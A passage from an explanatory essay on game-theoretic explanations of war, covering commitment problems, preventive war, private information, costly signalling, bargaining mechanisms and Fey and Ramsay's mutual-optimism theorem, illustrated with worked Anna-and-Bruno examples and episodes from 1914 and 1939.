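People often escape a Prisoner's Dilemma when they play it repeatedly, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon points out that this fails for the gunslingers, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. He also distinguishes better odds for the attacker from other advantages called "offensive". If attacking merely requires fewer resources than defending, the range of safe divisions narrows but never disappears. If modern weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care mainly about survival may become more cautious.

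Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then and began to worry about that advantage only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other causes of war more dangerous by leaving fewer safe agreements.

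### Does the dilemma depend on decision theory?

Anna's reasoning for attacking follows causal decision theory. Her choice can't affect Bruno's, and she gains 10 units by attacking if he keeps the peace and 30 if he attacks. Nash equilibrium makes the same assumption, since it compares a player's strategies while holding the other player's fixed.

Suppose instead that she follows evidential decision theory and thinks there is a probability q that Bruno will do the same as she does, whichever option she picks. Keeping the peace is then worth 50q to her, and attacking is worth 30q + 60 × (1 − q), so peace is better if q is above 0.75. Two evidential reasoners who both put q above 0.75 will therefore keep the peace without a sheriff.

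How much this helps depends partly on whether Dekel and Gul's objection to such reasoning is sound, and partly on how similar the opponents are. Two copies of the same reasoner in symmetric positions might easily pass the 75 per cent mark, but a rising power and a declining one face quite different choices.

### Preventive war

Suppose the dispute lasts two periods, with 100 units to divide in each. If Anna and Bruno fight today, the winner takes everything in both periods, and each loses 20 units. Anna would win today with probability 0.8, but Bruno is growing stronger, and by tomorrow her chance will have fallen to 0.1. Both know all of this.

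Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to Anna and 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 to Bruno. If they wait, Bruno could fight tomorrow and expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70. He won't accept less, so Anna can get at most 30 tomorrow. Even if he lets her have all 100 units today, she gets at most 130 from peace, so she attacks.

The fight is wasteful because both would do better if Anna took 160 of the 200 units and Bruno took 40. Anna would take everything today and 60 units tomorrow. But tomorrow Bruno could fight for an expected 70 units instead of accepting his 40. Even if he sincerely promises her the 60 units today, Anna has no reason to believe he will hand them over. They fight and lose 40 units because the most he can believably promise is 10 units less than she needs to choose peace.

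Evidential reasoning doesn't help with this promise. By tomorrow Bruno will have seen that Anna didn't attack, so paying or not paying will give him no further evidence about whether she would.

Patience makes peace harder here, whereas in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it makes cooperation easier, because patient players care more about future punishment. If Anna values each of tomorrow's units at only 0.7 of one of today's, fighting is worth 0.8 × 170 − 20 = 116 to her, and peace can give her up to 121. She attacks only if she values tomorrow's units at more than 0.8 of today's, because her main gain from fighting now is a secure future.

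Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later. It need not fear an attack or doubt the other side's motives. In his example, the United States did not expect Iraq to invade it after conquering Kuwait in 1990, but an Iraq that controlled much more of the world's oil could have charged higher prices, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

Fearon sees the same logic in Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but Austria would have had no way to enforce the promise once Russia was stronger. He does not claim that this problem alone produced the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But it may have made them more willing to risk war.

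A rising state can sometimes keep the peace by giving up part of its new strength. If Bruno could limit his growth so that Anna's chance tomorrow was 0.3 instead of 0.1, he would settle for 50 tomorrow, and she could get up to 150 from peace. Fearon suggests that European states did something similar when they let rivals make gains to match their own.

### Powell's general condition

Powell thinks many accounts of war rely too heavily on secrets. In the standard models, a state with complete information always prefers to satisfy a dissatisfied rival, whatever concessions that takes, because it keeps what fighting would have destroyed. He finds this a poor description of Britain in 1939. British leaders grew more willing to fight as they became surer of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him".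 Secrets also don't easily explain long civil wars, since the fighters usually know each other well after a few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

Powell looks for what can go wrong without secrets when two sides are dividing a stream of benefits. Either can use force to secure a share of the stream, which destroys some of it, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Let V be the total value of the stream. Let R(now) and R(next) be what the rising side can secure by fighting now or one period later, let D(now) be what the declining side can secure now, and let d be the discount factor. The two sides are certain to end up with an inefficient outcome if

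d × R(next) − R(now) > V − R(now) − D(now).

The left side is the coming shift in power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. For Anna and Bruno, without discounting, the shift is 70 − 20 = 50 and the saving is 200 − 20 − 140 = 40. The condition follows from Anna's choice. She attacks if she can secure more now than the most Bruno can credibly give her, which is everything today plus whatever he wouldn't fight for tomorrow.

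If the periods never end, the players are very patient, and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the condition holds when one side's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points at once. Peace can still be possible if the same rise happens more slowly.

The same condition covers first strikes. If Anna talks instead of attacking, Bruno can strike first. His payoff from fighting then rises from 0, as the victim, to 60, as the attacker. This increase is larger than the 40 units they would save by not fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this link between first strikes and shifting power, but they argue that no existing model of commitment problems meets the historian Geoffrey Blainey's requirement that a theory of war should also explain peace. In the example of Anna and Bruno, the fight settles the dispute only by assumption.

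A concession can also shift power itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one of the main reasons was the Finns' fear that Stalin would use them to press for more. In Fearon's formal model of such disputes, as Powell describes it, the two sides never fight if a side's chance of winning rises smoothly with the land it holds. The stronger side takes one slice after another, and no single slice is worth a war. War requires a jump in the chance of winning, such as when a side captures a mountain pass. Even a tiny jump can be enough if the players are patient, but Powell attributes this to the model's treatment of losses from war as a single sum, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fifth of the whole stream, the jump has to be at least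 25 percentage points, and Powell considers jumps that large less plausible.

Power may also shift inside a country. Suppose that Anna heads a faction that rules her country and has to leave a tenth of its wealth to a rival faction. In peacetime she has an even chance of losing office, in which case the factions swap shares. If she wins a war against Bruno, she is sure to stay in office. She would win with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the 100 units, so it is worth 0.6 × 80 × 0.9 = 43.2 to her. Under a peaceful settlement she expects half of whatever her country gets, so she would accept one only if her country got at least 86.4. Bruno, who expects 32 from the war, will concede at most 68. Her domestic rivals would gain by promising her a larger share if she lost office, but they can't bind themselves to the promise, so the two countries fight.

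Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, as the coin toss for the crown illustrated. The same reasoning applies to any wasteful way of settling a dispute, even a long war. The argument requires complete information so that both sides agree on the odds that a lottery would have to match. On this view, private information and the inability to commit are the only two broad explanations of war between rational states.

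### Strikes between fully informed parties

Powell adds in a footnote that, as Fearon suggested to him, the players may also be in a wasteful equilibrium even though a better one exists. Economists had already worked out such a case for strikes. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1991) showed that a rational, fully informed union and firm can go through several periods of strikes before they agree. Hans Haller and Steinar Holden had published essentially the same model in 1990.

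Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2012), in *Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions*, set out its rules. The union and the firm take turns proposing a wage, as in Rubinstein's game. After each refusal, the union decides whether to strike for that period, which leaves both sides with nothing, or to keep working at the old wage. Let Anna lead the union and Bruno the firm. The firm earns 100 units a period to divide between wages and profits, the old wage is 30, and a new contract lasts forever. Both again discount each period by 0.9, and Anna makes the first offer. The wage depends on when they expect her to strike:

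- If she never strikes, Bruno has no reason to pay more than the old wage, and it stays at 30.
- If she strikes after every refusal, they reach Rubinstein's division, and the wage is 52.6.
- If she strikes only when Bruno refuses her offer, and keeps her members at work when she refuses his, the wage is 30 + 70/1.9, or about 66.8. Refusing his offers now costs her less, while refusing hers still costs him a period's profit.

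Each of these can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Anna loses 30 units by striking for a period, but she will do it if she expects that backing down would convince Bruno she will never strike again, which would leave her at 30 for good. In all three cases, Anna and Bruno sign at once and waste nothing.

An actual strike becomes possible when they use the best and worst of these outcomes as threats. Suppose both expect a two-period strike, after which they will sign at 50. Two periods without income followed by 50 forever are worth as much as a steady 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 from the start. Both would be better off signing at 50 now, but neither wants to be the one to suggest it:

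- If Anna proposes a settlement early or calls off the strike, Bruno concludes that the union will no longer strike, and he refuses to pay more than 30. She prefers 40.5.
- Bruno's turn to propose comes in the second period. If he makes a serious offer then, Anna concludes that he will give way, and she holds out for the high wage. That would leave him about 36.8 a period. If he waits out the rest of the strike instead, he gets the equivalent of 45.

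After the two periods, Anna asks for 50 because she would get only 30 if she asked for anything else. Bruno accepts because refusing would bring another strike and then the high wage. Each of them is doing the best they can at every step. This answers Kennan's argument about predictable strikes, because Anna and Bruno can predict exactly how their strike will end, but either would be worse off if they proposed skipping to that outcome.

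This works only if the old wage is low enough, a condition that Rusinowska and Ozkardas (2015) derive for parties whose patience changes over time. If the old wage were 45, Anna would rather keep it than strike for two periods to get 50. Bolt (1995) showed that the simple plan for getting the highest wage fails if the union is more patient than the firm, although a modified version works.

Fernandez and Glazer found that strikes can last for a stretch of real time even when the gaps between offers are very short. They suggested that their result also bears on tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let both players choose actions that determine their payoffs while they disagree, and again found that there can be several equilibria, some with wasteful delay. Avery and Zemsky (1994), in *Money Burning and Multiple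 Equilibria in Bargaining*, simplified the idea to a model in which a player can destroy some of the value at stake during the talks.

Powell considers this at best a weak explanation of wasteful fights unless someone can show why players would end up in a bad equilibrium when a better one is available. Fearon makes a similar point about a milder version of the first-strike problem, in which each state wants to attack only if it expects the other to attack. He finds it far-fetched that two governments would fail to solve a pure coordination problem when they can talk to each other.

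Talking may be harder for Anna and Bruno, because whoever suggests an early settlement looks weak. A mediator who proposed 50 to both at the same moment might avoid this problem, since neither would have to go first. But they could also treat willingness to listen to the mediator as a sign of weakness, and the definitions of rationality, intelligence and equilibrium allow that. To rule out the strike, an analyst must also assume that the parties will reach an efficient equilibrium.

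## Can agents with private information fight in equilibrium?

The fully informed union and firm could strike only because their game had several equilibria, some of them bad. If one side has private information, a fight can occur even when the game has a single equilibrium.

Suppose again that Anna and Bruno have even odds in a fight and that she would lose 20 units by fighting. Bruno is either soft, and would lose 20, or tough, and would lose 5, and only he knows which. A tough Bruno need not be a better fighter. He may care so much about the prize that the damage matters less to him by comparison, which political scientists call resolve. Their common prior is that Bruno is soft with probability w, and they play an equilibrium.

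### Risk and return

Anna makes a final demand, and Bruno either accepts it or fights. As before, a fight is worth 30 units to a soft Bruno and 45 to a tough one, so Anna has two sensible demands:

- If she demands 55, Bruno accepts whether he is soft or tough, and she gets 55 for certain.
- If she demands 70, a soft Bruno accepts and a tough one fights. She gets 70 with probability w and otherwise expects 30, for an average of 30 + 40w.

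The higher demand is better for her when w is above 0.625. When w is 0.5, she makes the safe demand, as she did earlier in this example. When w is 0.8, she expects 62 from demanding 70, so she takes the risk, and they fight one time in five. She knows how often Bruno will refuse, so she hasn't miscalculated, and they agree on the odds of victory. Fearon used a model like this to argue against Blainey's claim that states are very unlikely to fight if they agree about their relative power.

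Anna gains 7 units on average by taking the risk. A soft Bruno loses 15 units and a tough Bruno gets 45 either way, so Bruno's average loss is 12. Fights waste the 5-unit difference between his average loss and her gain.

Fearon proved a more general result for a risk-neutral state A that doesn't know B's cost of war. He assumed that B's cost can be anything from zero upward, and that if the cost is at least a given level, the chance that it lies just above that level never falls as the level rises. Under these assumptions, A has one best demand, which carries some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough.

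For example, suppose Bruno's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40. Anna can safely demand 50. If she demands 51, she almost always gets it, but there is a 1-in-40 chance of a fight that leaves her 20 units worse off. On average, she gains about 1 unit and loses about half a unit, so she raises her demand. She stops at 60, where they fight one time in four. She would avoid all risk only if a fight cost her at least 40.

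Kennan's argument that the parties could sign in advance whatever ending a theory predicts doesn't apply to such fights. Anna knows that one dispute in five will end in a fight, but not whether this one will. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, turned this uncertainty into an objection. He argued that if the parties are truly uncertain, their uncertainty must be compatible with peace as well as war, so a researcher can't use it to predict which will follow. Stating the theory in probabilities, he argued, doesn't remove the problem. Fearon had anticipated and accepted a similar complaint, that states always have secrets, but he thought a specific model could still identify what makes war more likely. In the model here, Anna becomes willing to risk a fight when w rises past 0.625, or when her own losses from fighting fall far enough.

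### Why Bruno can't just tell her

Anna has no reason to believe Bruno if he merely says that he is tough, because a soft Bruno would say the same. A soft Bruno would gain 15 units if the claim persuaded her to ask for 55 instead of 70, so she ignores it and still demands 70. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and they bind nobody.

Fearon added a stage to his own model in which B can announce anything it likes before A makes its demand. He proved that if A has a single best demand without the announcement, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. The proof covers only equilibria in which A doesn't choose its demand at random, though Fearon suspected that the result holds for the others too. B's announcement may still change what A believes. For instance, if a speech by Bruno lowered Anna's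 w from 0.8 to 0.7, she would think him more likely to be tough but would still demand 70.

The result also depends on the final demand. Anna's demand of 70 leaves a soft Bruno with 30, which is all he would expect from a fight, so he risks nothing by bluffing. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, analysed a similar model in which both sides share the gains from avoiding conflict. In that model, a state that demands more convinces its adversary that it is more resolved, even though making the demand doesn't itself lower its payoff, as long as a credible high demand isn't certain to succeed. A soft Bruno who could get 50 by asking modestly might not want to risk that by bluffing.

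Fearon mentions that a state may also hide its strength because revealing it would help the enemy prepare, or hide its willingness to fight because it doesn't want to look like the aggressor.

### Signals that cost something

Actions can be more convincing than words if they are costly. Fearon lists five common examples: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public threats that would embarrass a leader at home if she backed down. He notes that the last does not fit the model of a state as a single decision-maker. An action carries information only if a less resolved state might not want to copy it.

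Bruno can't convince Anna that he is tough simply by spending money before her final demand. A tough Bruno ends up with 45 units whether or not she believes him, so he has no reason to spend anything, while a soft Bruno stands to gain 15 units from being believed.

Suppose instead that the two follow a custom of splitting evenly whatever they save by not fighting. If Anna thinks Bruno is soft, they get 50 each. If she is sure he is tough, he gets 57.5 and she gets 42.5. Before they settle, Bruno can mobilise his troops, which has a 30 per cent chance of starting a fight that neither can stop.

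- A soft Bruno who mobilises expects 0.7 × 57.5 + 0.3 × 30 = 49.25, so he prefers to stay quiet and take 50.
- A tough Bruno who mobilises expects 0.7 × 57.5 + 0.3 × 45 = 53.75, so he prefers to mobilise.

Only a tough Bruno mobilises, so Anna is right to believe he is tough when he does. But if he is tough one time in five, they now fight in 6 per cent of disputes, even though a tough Bruno would also have accepted an even split. A safer kind of mobilisation wouldn't convince Anna, because a soft Bruno would copy it if the chance of a fight were below about 27 per cent. Fearon concluded that costly signals generally leave some risk of war and may even increase it, since a rational state may accept a real danger of war to show that it would fight.

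His main example is July 1914. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say it even if it were false. Three days earlier the secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia, the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that the British and French might promise Russia support to avoid alienating it. He thought they might do so perhaps believing that Germany was bluffing when it said that its own mobilisation would mean war.

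Bethmann also concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would already have found it harder to back down. Fearon thinks these incentives caused the misjudgements to persist, but he doesn't claim that they caused the war by themselves.

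### Does a secret make fighting unavoidable?

An even split, or any other division that gives Anna between 30 and 55, would satisfy her and both types of Bruno, so his private information doesn't force them to fight. The risk of a fight comes from letting Anna make a final demand without knowing his cost. If Bruno made the demand instead, they would never fight, because he knows the least she would accept. He would ask for 70, and she would accept the remaining 30.

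The outcome also depends on the demand being final. Once Bruno refuses to concede 70, Anna can infer that he is tough, and she would rather ask for 55 than fight. But if Bruno expected her to lower her demand, he might refuse 70 even when he is soft.

Anna has no reason to give up her position, because her risky demand gives her 62, while the safe demand would give her 55 and an even split 50. If Bruno is free to lie and to fight, no arrangement can give her more than 62, and she can get 62 only if she fights every tough Bruno. Each fight is wasteful in hindsight, since both would have done better with 52 for her and 48 for him. But removing the fights would make Anna worse off, just as getting Myerson's seller to sell all his good stock would leave someone worse off.

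The revelation principle lets economists study whether a clever procedure could do better in other disputes without examining every possible sequence of offers, threats and mediators. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask each party in private for its type, work out what that type would have done in the equilibrium, and bring about the result. If Bruno could gain by lying to the mediator, he could also have gained in the original game by behaving like the other type, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium. Honest answers are therefore an equilibrium too, and they lead to the same outcomes.

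With Anna's risky demand, for example, the mediator would give her 70 if Bruno said he was soft and send them to fight if he said he was tough. To learn what any procedure could achieve, an analyst needs to study only mediators to whom the parties have no reason to lie.

### Buyers and sellers

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, applied this method to a seller with one object and a possible buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation of it. They wanted a procedure in which honesty pays, neither trader expects to lose by taking part, and the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. They proved that no such procedure exists without outside money, under these conditions:

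- The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval, with no gaps.
- The intervals overlap, so either trader might turn out to value the object more.
- Both traders are neutral about risk, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.

Suppose that the buyer's and seller's valuations are independently and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, the average gain is 16.7. The seller will report his valuation honestly only if, for each unit it falls, his expected profit rises by his probability of selling. Adding up these increases, starting from zero profit for a seller who values the object at 100 and never sells, gives the seller an average profit of 16.7, the whole expected gain from trade. The buyer must also receive 16.7 on average. Together they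 need twice what trade creates, so an outsider would have to supply the other 16.7.

Without that money, under the best procedure they trade only when the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. They could use a game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, in which both name a price at once and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium the seller asks for two-thirds of his valuation plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of hers plus about 8. If the seller values the object at 40 and the buyer at 60, he asks for about 52 and she offers about 48, so they don't trade and they lose a gain of 20. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail like this, but they are the least valuable ones, so the traders lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

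The condition about gaps matters, as an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite shows. The seller values the object at either 1 or 4 and the buyer at either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2 is fully efficient, because both accept it exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. If each valuation had even a small chance of falling anywhere between its two values, no procedure could be fully efficient.

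Two traders may have nothing to gain from trading, but Anna and Bruno always lose something by fighting, and both know it. They might therefore hope to do better than the traders.

### Secret costs and secret strength

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked what any bargaining procedure could achieve when two states can divide a prize or fight over it. They assumed a common prior, neutrality about risk, and peaceful settlements that waste nothing. Either side can reject a settlement and fight, even after learning something from the talks. (A model in which both must agree to fight gives different answers, which bear on the idea that wars start because both sides are optimistic.)

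Fey and Ramsay found that it matters a great deal whether a state is unsure about its opponent's resolve or its opponent's strength. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German arms but unsure how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would defend itself, but not how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

If both sides know the odds of victory and only their costs of fighting are secret, some procedure always prevents a fight. An arbitrator can propose a division that matches the odds. Anna and Bruno would each get 50, which is more than either could expect from fighting, whatever their costs.

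But an arrangement that always keeps the peace can't reward anyone for being tough. If a tough Bruno got better terms on average, a soft Bruno would imitate him, since doing so couldn't lead to a fight. Fey and Ramsay proved that when the two sides' costs of fighting are independent and can be as low as zero, such an arrangement must give every type an average settlement that exactly matches its odds of winning. They also showed that in any equilibrium of any procedure, a higher cost of fighting never raises a side's risk of war or its expected payoff.

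In the running example, peaceful divisions other than 50–50 are possible because Bruno's cost is never below 5. Peace can also follow from a modest change in the rules. In the usual model where the sides take turns making offers, the side making an offer can't fight, and there is a risk of war. Fey and Ramsay discuss a version by Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar in which either side can go to war at any point, even when it is its turn to make an offer. This version has an equilibrium without war.

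Private information about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose that Anna and Bruno are each strong or weak with equal probability, independently of each other, and that each knows only their own strength. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning a fight. Otherwise, the strong one wins nine times out of ten. Both know that each would lose 15 units in a fight.

1. Imagine a procedure that always keeps the peace. A weak Anna could get whatever a strong Anna gets by behaving in the same way. The two must therefore expect the same settlement on average.
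2. A strong Anna would win 70 per cent of the time, so she expects 55 from a fight. Whatever she learns in the talks, her settlements must average at least that much.
3. It follows that Anna must get at least 55 on average whether she is strong or weak. The same reasoning applies to Bruno. They would need 110 units, and they have only 100.

So every procedure that lets them refuse a settlement sometimes ends in a fight, even though there is always a division that both prefer to fighting. Fey and Ramsay proved the general result, assuming that types are independent, costs are known, and a stronger type never has worse odds. No procedure can guarantee peace if the total cost of war, as a share of the prize, is less than the strongest Anna's expected chance of winning minus an average Anna's chance against the strongest Bruno. In the example, this difference is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points,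 and the total cost is 30 units out of 100. An outsider who added 10 units to the prize could guarantee peace by giving them 55 each.

If the total losses from fighting are at least as large as the difference, some procedure keeps the peace. With losses of 20 each, an even split is just enough to prevent a fight. But other procedures may still fail, as William Reed's model of a final offer illustrates. Suppose only Bruno knows the odds, and Anna's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. Each would again lose 15 in a fight. Bruno never needs more than 55 to settle and Anna expects 35 from a fight, so any division that gives her between 35 and 45 keeps the peace. But if she can make a final demand, she does best by asking for 55, and they fight one time in four. If each lost only 5 in a fight, Bruno could need as much as 65 to settle and Anna would need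 45. Together that is more than the 100 available, so no procedure would always keep the peace.

Bruno's refusal is bad news for Anna in this example, because he fights only when her chance of winning is below 40 per cent. When only his cost is secret, she learns nothing from a refusal about how well she would do in a fight. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, stress that a state unsure of its opponent's costs needs to know only how likely the opponent is to fight. A state unsure of its opponent's strength also needs to know which opponents would fight. They compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where winning suggests that the other bidders valued the prize less.

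### Choosing to keep secrets

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, showed that states can create the private information that the models above take as given. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military strength, then bargain, and go to war if they fail to agree. In a large class of such models, states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

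Anna and Bruno can show how this might happen. Suppose each would lose 20 units in a fight, and Bruno makes the final offer this time. Before he does, Anna can secretly spend 5 units on weapons that raise her chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent.

- If Bruno were sure that she had no weapons, he would offer her 30. She would then do better to arm, refuse the offer and fight, which is worth 60 to her, or 55 after paying for the weapons.
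- If he were sure that she had armed, he would offer her 60. She could then leave the weapons unbought, accept the 60 and save 5 units.

Neither belief can be part of an equilibrium, so Anna has to be unpredictable. In the only equilibrium, she arms with probability 3/7, and Bruno offers 60 with probability 5/6 and 30 with probability 1/6. They fight when she has armed and he offers 30, which happens with probability 1/14. Neither had private information when the game began, and both knew all its rules and payoffs.

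Meirowitz and Sartori suggest that this helps explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about the balance of power. Lindsey (2015) points out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that states could sometimes reveal their strength, since soldiers and leaders have found many cheap and credible ways to do so. But he argues that both strong and weak states may prefer to hide it.

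Arming can also complicate efforts to make peace. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, treat a destructive war as a kind of punishment for entering a dispute. An institution that makes disputes less likely to end in war weakens that punishment, so states may arm more, which could cancel some of the benefit.

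## Can rational agents disagree about who would win?

In the private-information examples, Anna and Bruno started from the same odds and differed only because one had secretly learnt something. People on the brink of war often seem to disagree more deeply. In *The Causes of War* (1973), Blainey argued that crises usually end in war when the two sides have conflicting estimates of their relative power. Political scientists call this the mutual optimism explanation of war.

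Suppose Anna puts her chance of winning at a, Bruno puts his at b, and a fight again costs each of them 20 units. Anna needs at least 100a − 20 units to settle and Bruno needs at least 100b − 20, so no division of the 100 units at stake satisfies both if a + b is above 1.4. If each is 75 per cent sure of winning, each needs 55 units, for a total of 110. If each is 65 per cent sure, each needs only 45, and they can settle even though they can't both be right. Overconfidence on one side can be enough to rule out a settlement, as when Anna puts her chance at 95 per cent and Bruno correctly puts his at 50.

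When each side thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, a fair coin toss won't prevent a fight, because each values the toss at 50 and the fight at 55. The fight is still wasteful, because both would prefer a contest with negligible losses, such as a duel between two champions, if they considered it as good a test of strength as a war and the loser would accept the result. Each would value that contest at 75.

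If rationality just means maximising expected utility, a rational agent can have any beliefs. Many theorists think this definition is too permissive, and that two rational agents could not disagree about who would win.

### The Harsanyi doctrine

Fearon holds that rational agents with the same information would reach the same conclusion about the odds of winning. Theorists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, and in a formal model it amounts to assuming a common prior. On this view, rational agents can disagree about the odds only if at least one of them has private information.

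The doctrine rules out many familiar accounts of why leaders were overconfident. If nationalist feeling made them overconfident, for example, they were not fully rational. Complexity is a harder case, because two general staffs might study the same maps and armies and still make different forecasts, just as two chess masters looking at the same board can disagree about who is winning. Fearon classes this as bounded rationality, meaning that the agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know. On this view, fully rational leaders could settle any disagreement by sharing what they know, if they had no reason to lie.

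### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to the same event. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never share it.

Suppose one of four situations holds, and Anna and Bruno agree on how likely each situation is. Each then gets a coloured report from their spies.

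| Situation | Chances in 80 | Who would win | Anna's report | Bruno's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Anna | red | blue |
| 2 | 1 | Bruno | red | blue |
| 3 | 15 | Bruno | green | blue |
| 4 | 60 | Anna | green | yellow |

Suppose the true situation is 1. Anna has a red report, so she knows that the situation is 1 or 2 and puts her chance of winning at 4 in 5. Bruno has a blue report, so he considers situations 1, 2 and 3 possible and puts his own chance at 16 in 20, which is also 4 in 5. Each knows how confident the other is, because Anna can tell that Bruno's report is blue, and Bruno knows that Anna would put her chance at 4 in 5 whichever report she had.

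Anna and Bruno disagree and both know it, but their disagreement isn't common knowledge. Bruno thinks situation 3 is likely. In that situation, Anna would have a green report and would think Bruno probably had a yellow one and so knew he would lose. He therefore can't be sure that she knows how confident he is.

If they honestly announce their estimates, the disagreement disappears. Bruno says 80 per cent, which tells Anna that his report isn't yellow. If her report were green, she would now know she would lose. Instead, she says her estimate is still 80 per cent. Bruno concludes that her report is red and lowers his estimate of his own chance of winning to 20 per cent.

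The theorem's proof relies on averages. An event that is common knowledge can be divided into whole groups of situations that Anna can't tell apart, and also into whole groups that Bruno can't tell apart. If Anna's estimate is the same in each of her groups, it must equal the average over the whole event, and the same is true of Bruno's. With a common prior, they share the same average, so their estimates are equal.

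This doesn't yet rule out a war, because governments seldom have common knowledge of each other's estimates. But they may well have common knowledge that they are about to fight.

### A contest that nobody enters

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) built on this point and introduced its argument with a dice game. Suppose Anna and Bruno each roll a die and see only their own number. They then say at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the one with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a fee of less than one-sixth. If either declines, no money changes hands.

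If Anna thought only about her own die, she would play with a 4 or higher. A 4 beats three of the six numbers that Bruno might have, loses to two and ties with one, so it wins one-sixth on average, which is more than the fee. But she should also consider when Bruno would agree to play:

1. If Bruno plays only with a 4 or higher, Anna can't win with a 4. The best she can do is tie and lose the fee, so she should play only with a 5 or a 6. The same is true of Bruno.
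2. If Bruno plays only with a 5 or a 6, Anna can't win with a 5 either. Both should now play only with a 6.
3. If both play only with a 6, every game is a tie, and they pay the fee for nothing. So neither should play at all.

More generally, a player who rolls the lowest number that either of them is willing to play with can never win. In a war, the number on the die stands for what a government privately knows about its troops or allies. Good news makes the government optimistic, but an opponent that is also willing to fight has probably had good news too.

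### Fey and Ramsay's theorem

The theorem extends this reasoning to any game that meets certain conditions:

- The two sides have a common prior and draw every correct inference from their information.
- They fight only if both stand firm, and when they fight, both know it.
- Either side can choose a settlement instead, whatever the other does. The terms may depend on the true situation, but not on how the two sides behaved.
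- A war costs both sides something, and a settlement wastes nothing.

Under these conditions, no Bayesian Nash equilibrium includes a war. Anna and Bruno each stand firm only when they expect at least as much from fighting as from settling. Averaged over all the situations in which they would fight, Anna's winnings minus 20 must therefore be at least as large as her settlement, and the same must be true of Bruno. Their winnings total 100, as do their settlements, so adding the two inequalities gives 100 − 40 ≥ 100, which is impossible.

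The argument also applies to the spies' reports. Suppose the settlement is an even split. Anna and Bruno each expect 60 from a fight by their own estimates, so both seem ready to stand firm. But if Anna has a green report and Bruno is willing to fight, his report must be blue. That means they are in situation 3, where she would lose, so she fights only if her report is red. Bruno can work this out. He realises that if Anna stands firm, she would probably beat him, so he settles.

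Fey and Ramsay also describe the result in terms of a telephone hotline. If it is common knowledge that two countries are about to fight, at least one will want to call with an offer the other would accept. Fey and Ramsay do not consider wars over a final demand counterexamples, because the side that made the demand would rather lower it than fight.

They suggest that historians reconsider some accounts of how wars began. German leaders in 1914, for example, may not have been optimistic about fighting France and Russia. Moltke, the chief of the general staff, favoured a preventive war because he expected to have to fight Russia before long anyway, with worse chances, which points to a commitment problem.

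### How much irrationality the theorem can withstand

A fully rational agent also learns from what she isn't told. Suppose a guard wakes a ruler if an army approaches and otherwise lets her sleep. If she sleeps until morning, she should conclude that no army came. An inattentive ruler might miss this and still think an army may have come. Fey and Ramsay prove that their theorem still holds for agents who make this kind of mistake, and for some who ignore bad news.

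Their proof requires the mistakes to meet two conditions. First, an agent must never rule out the truth. If Anna is certain that she isn't in the situation where she would lose, she may fight no matter what Bruno does. Second, whenever the set of possibilities she considers in one situation overlaps with the set she considers in another, one set must contain the other.

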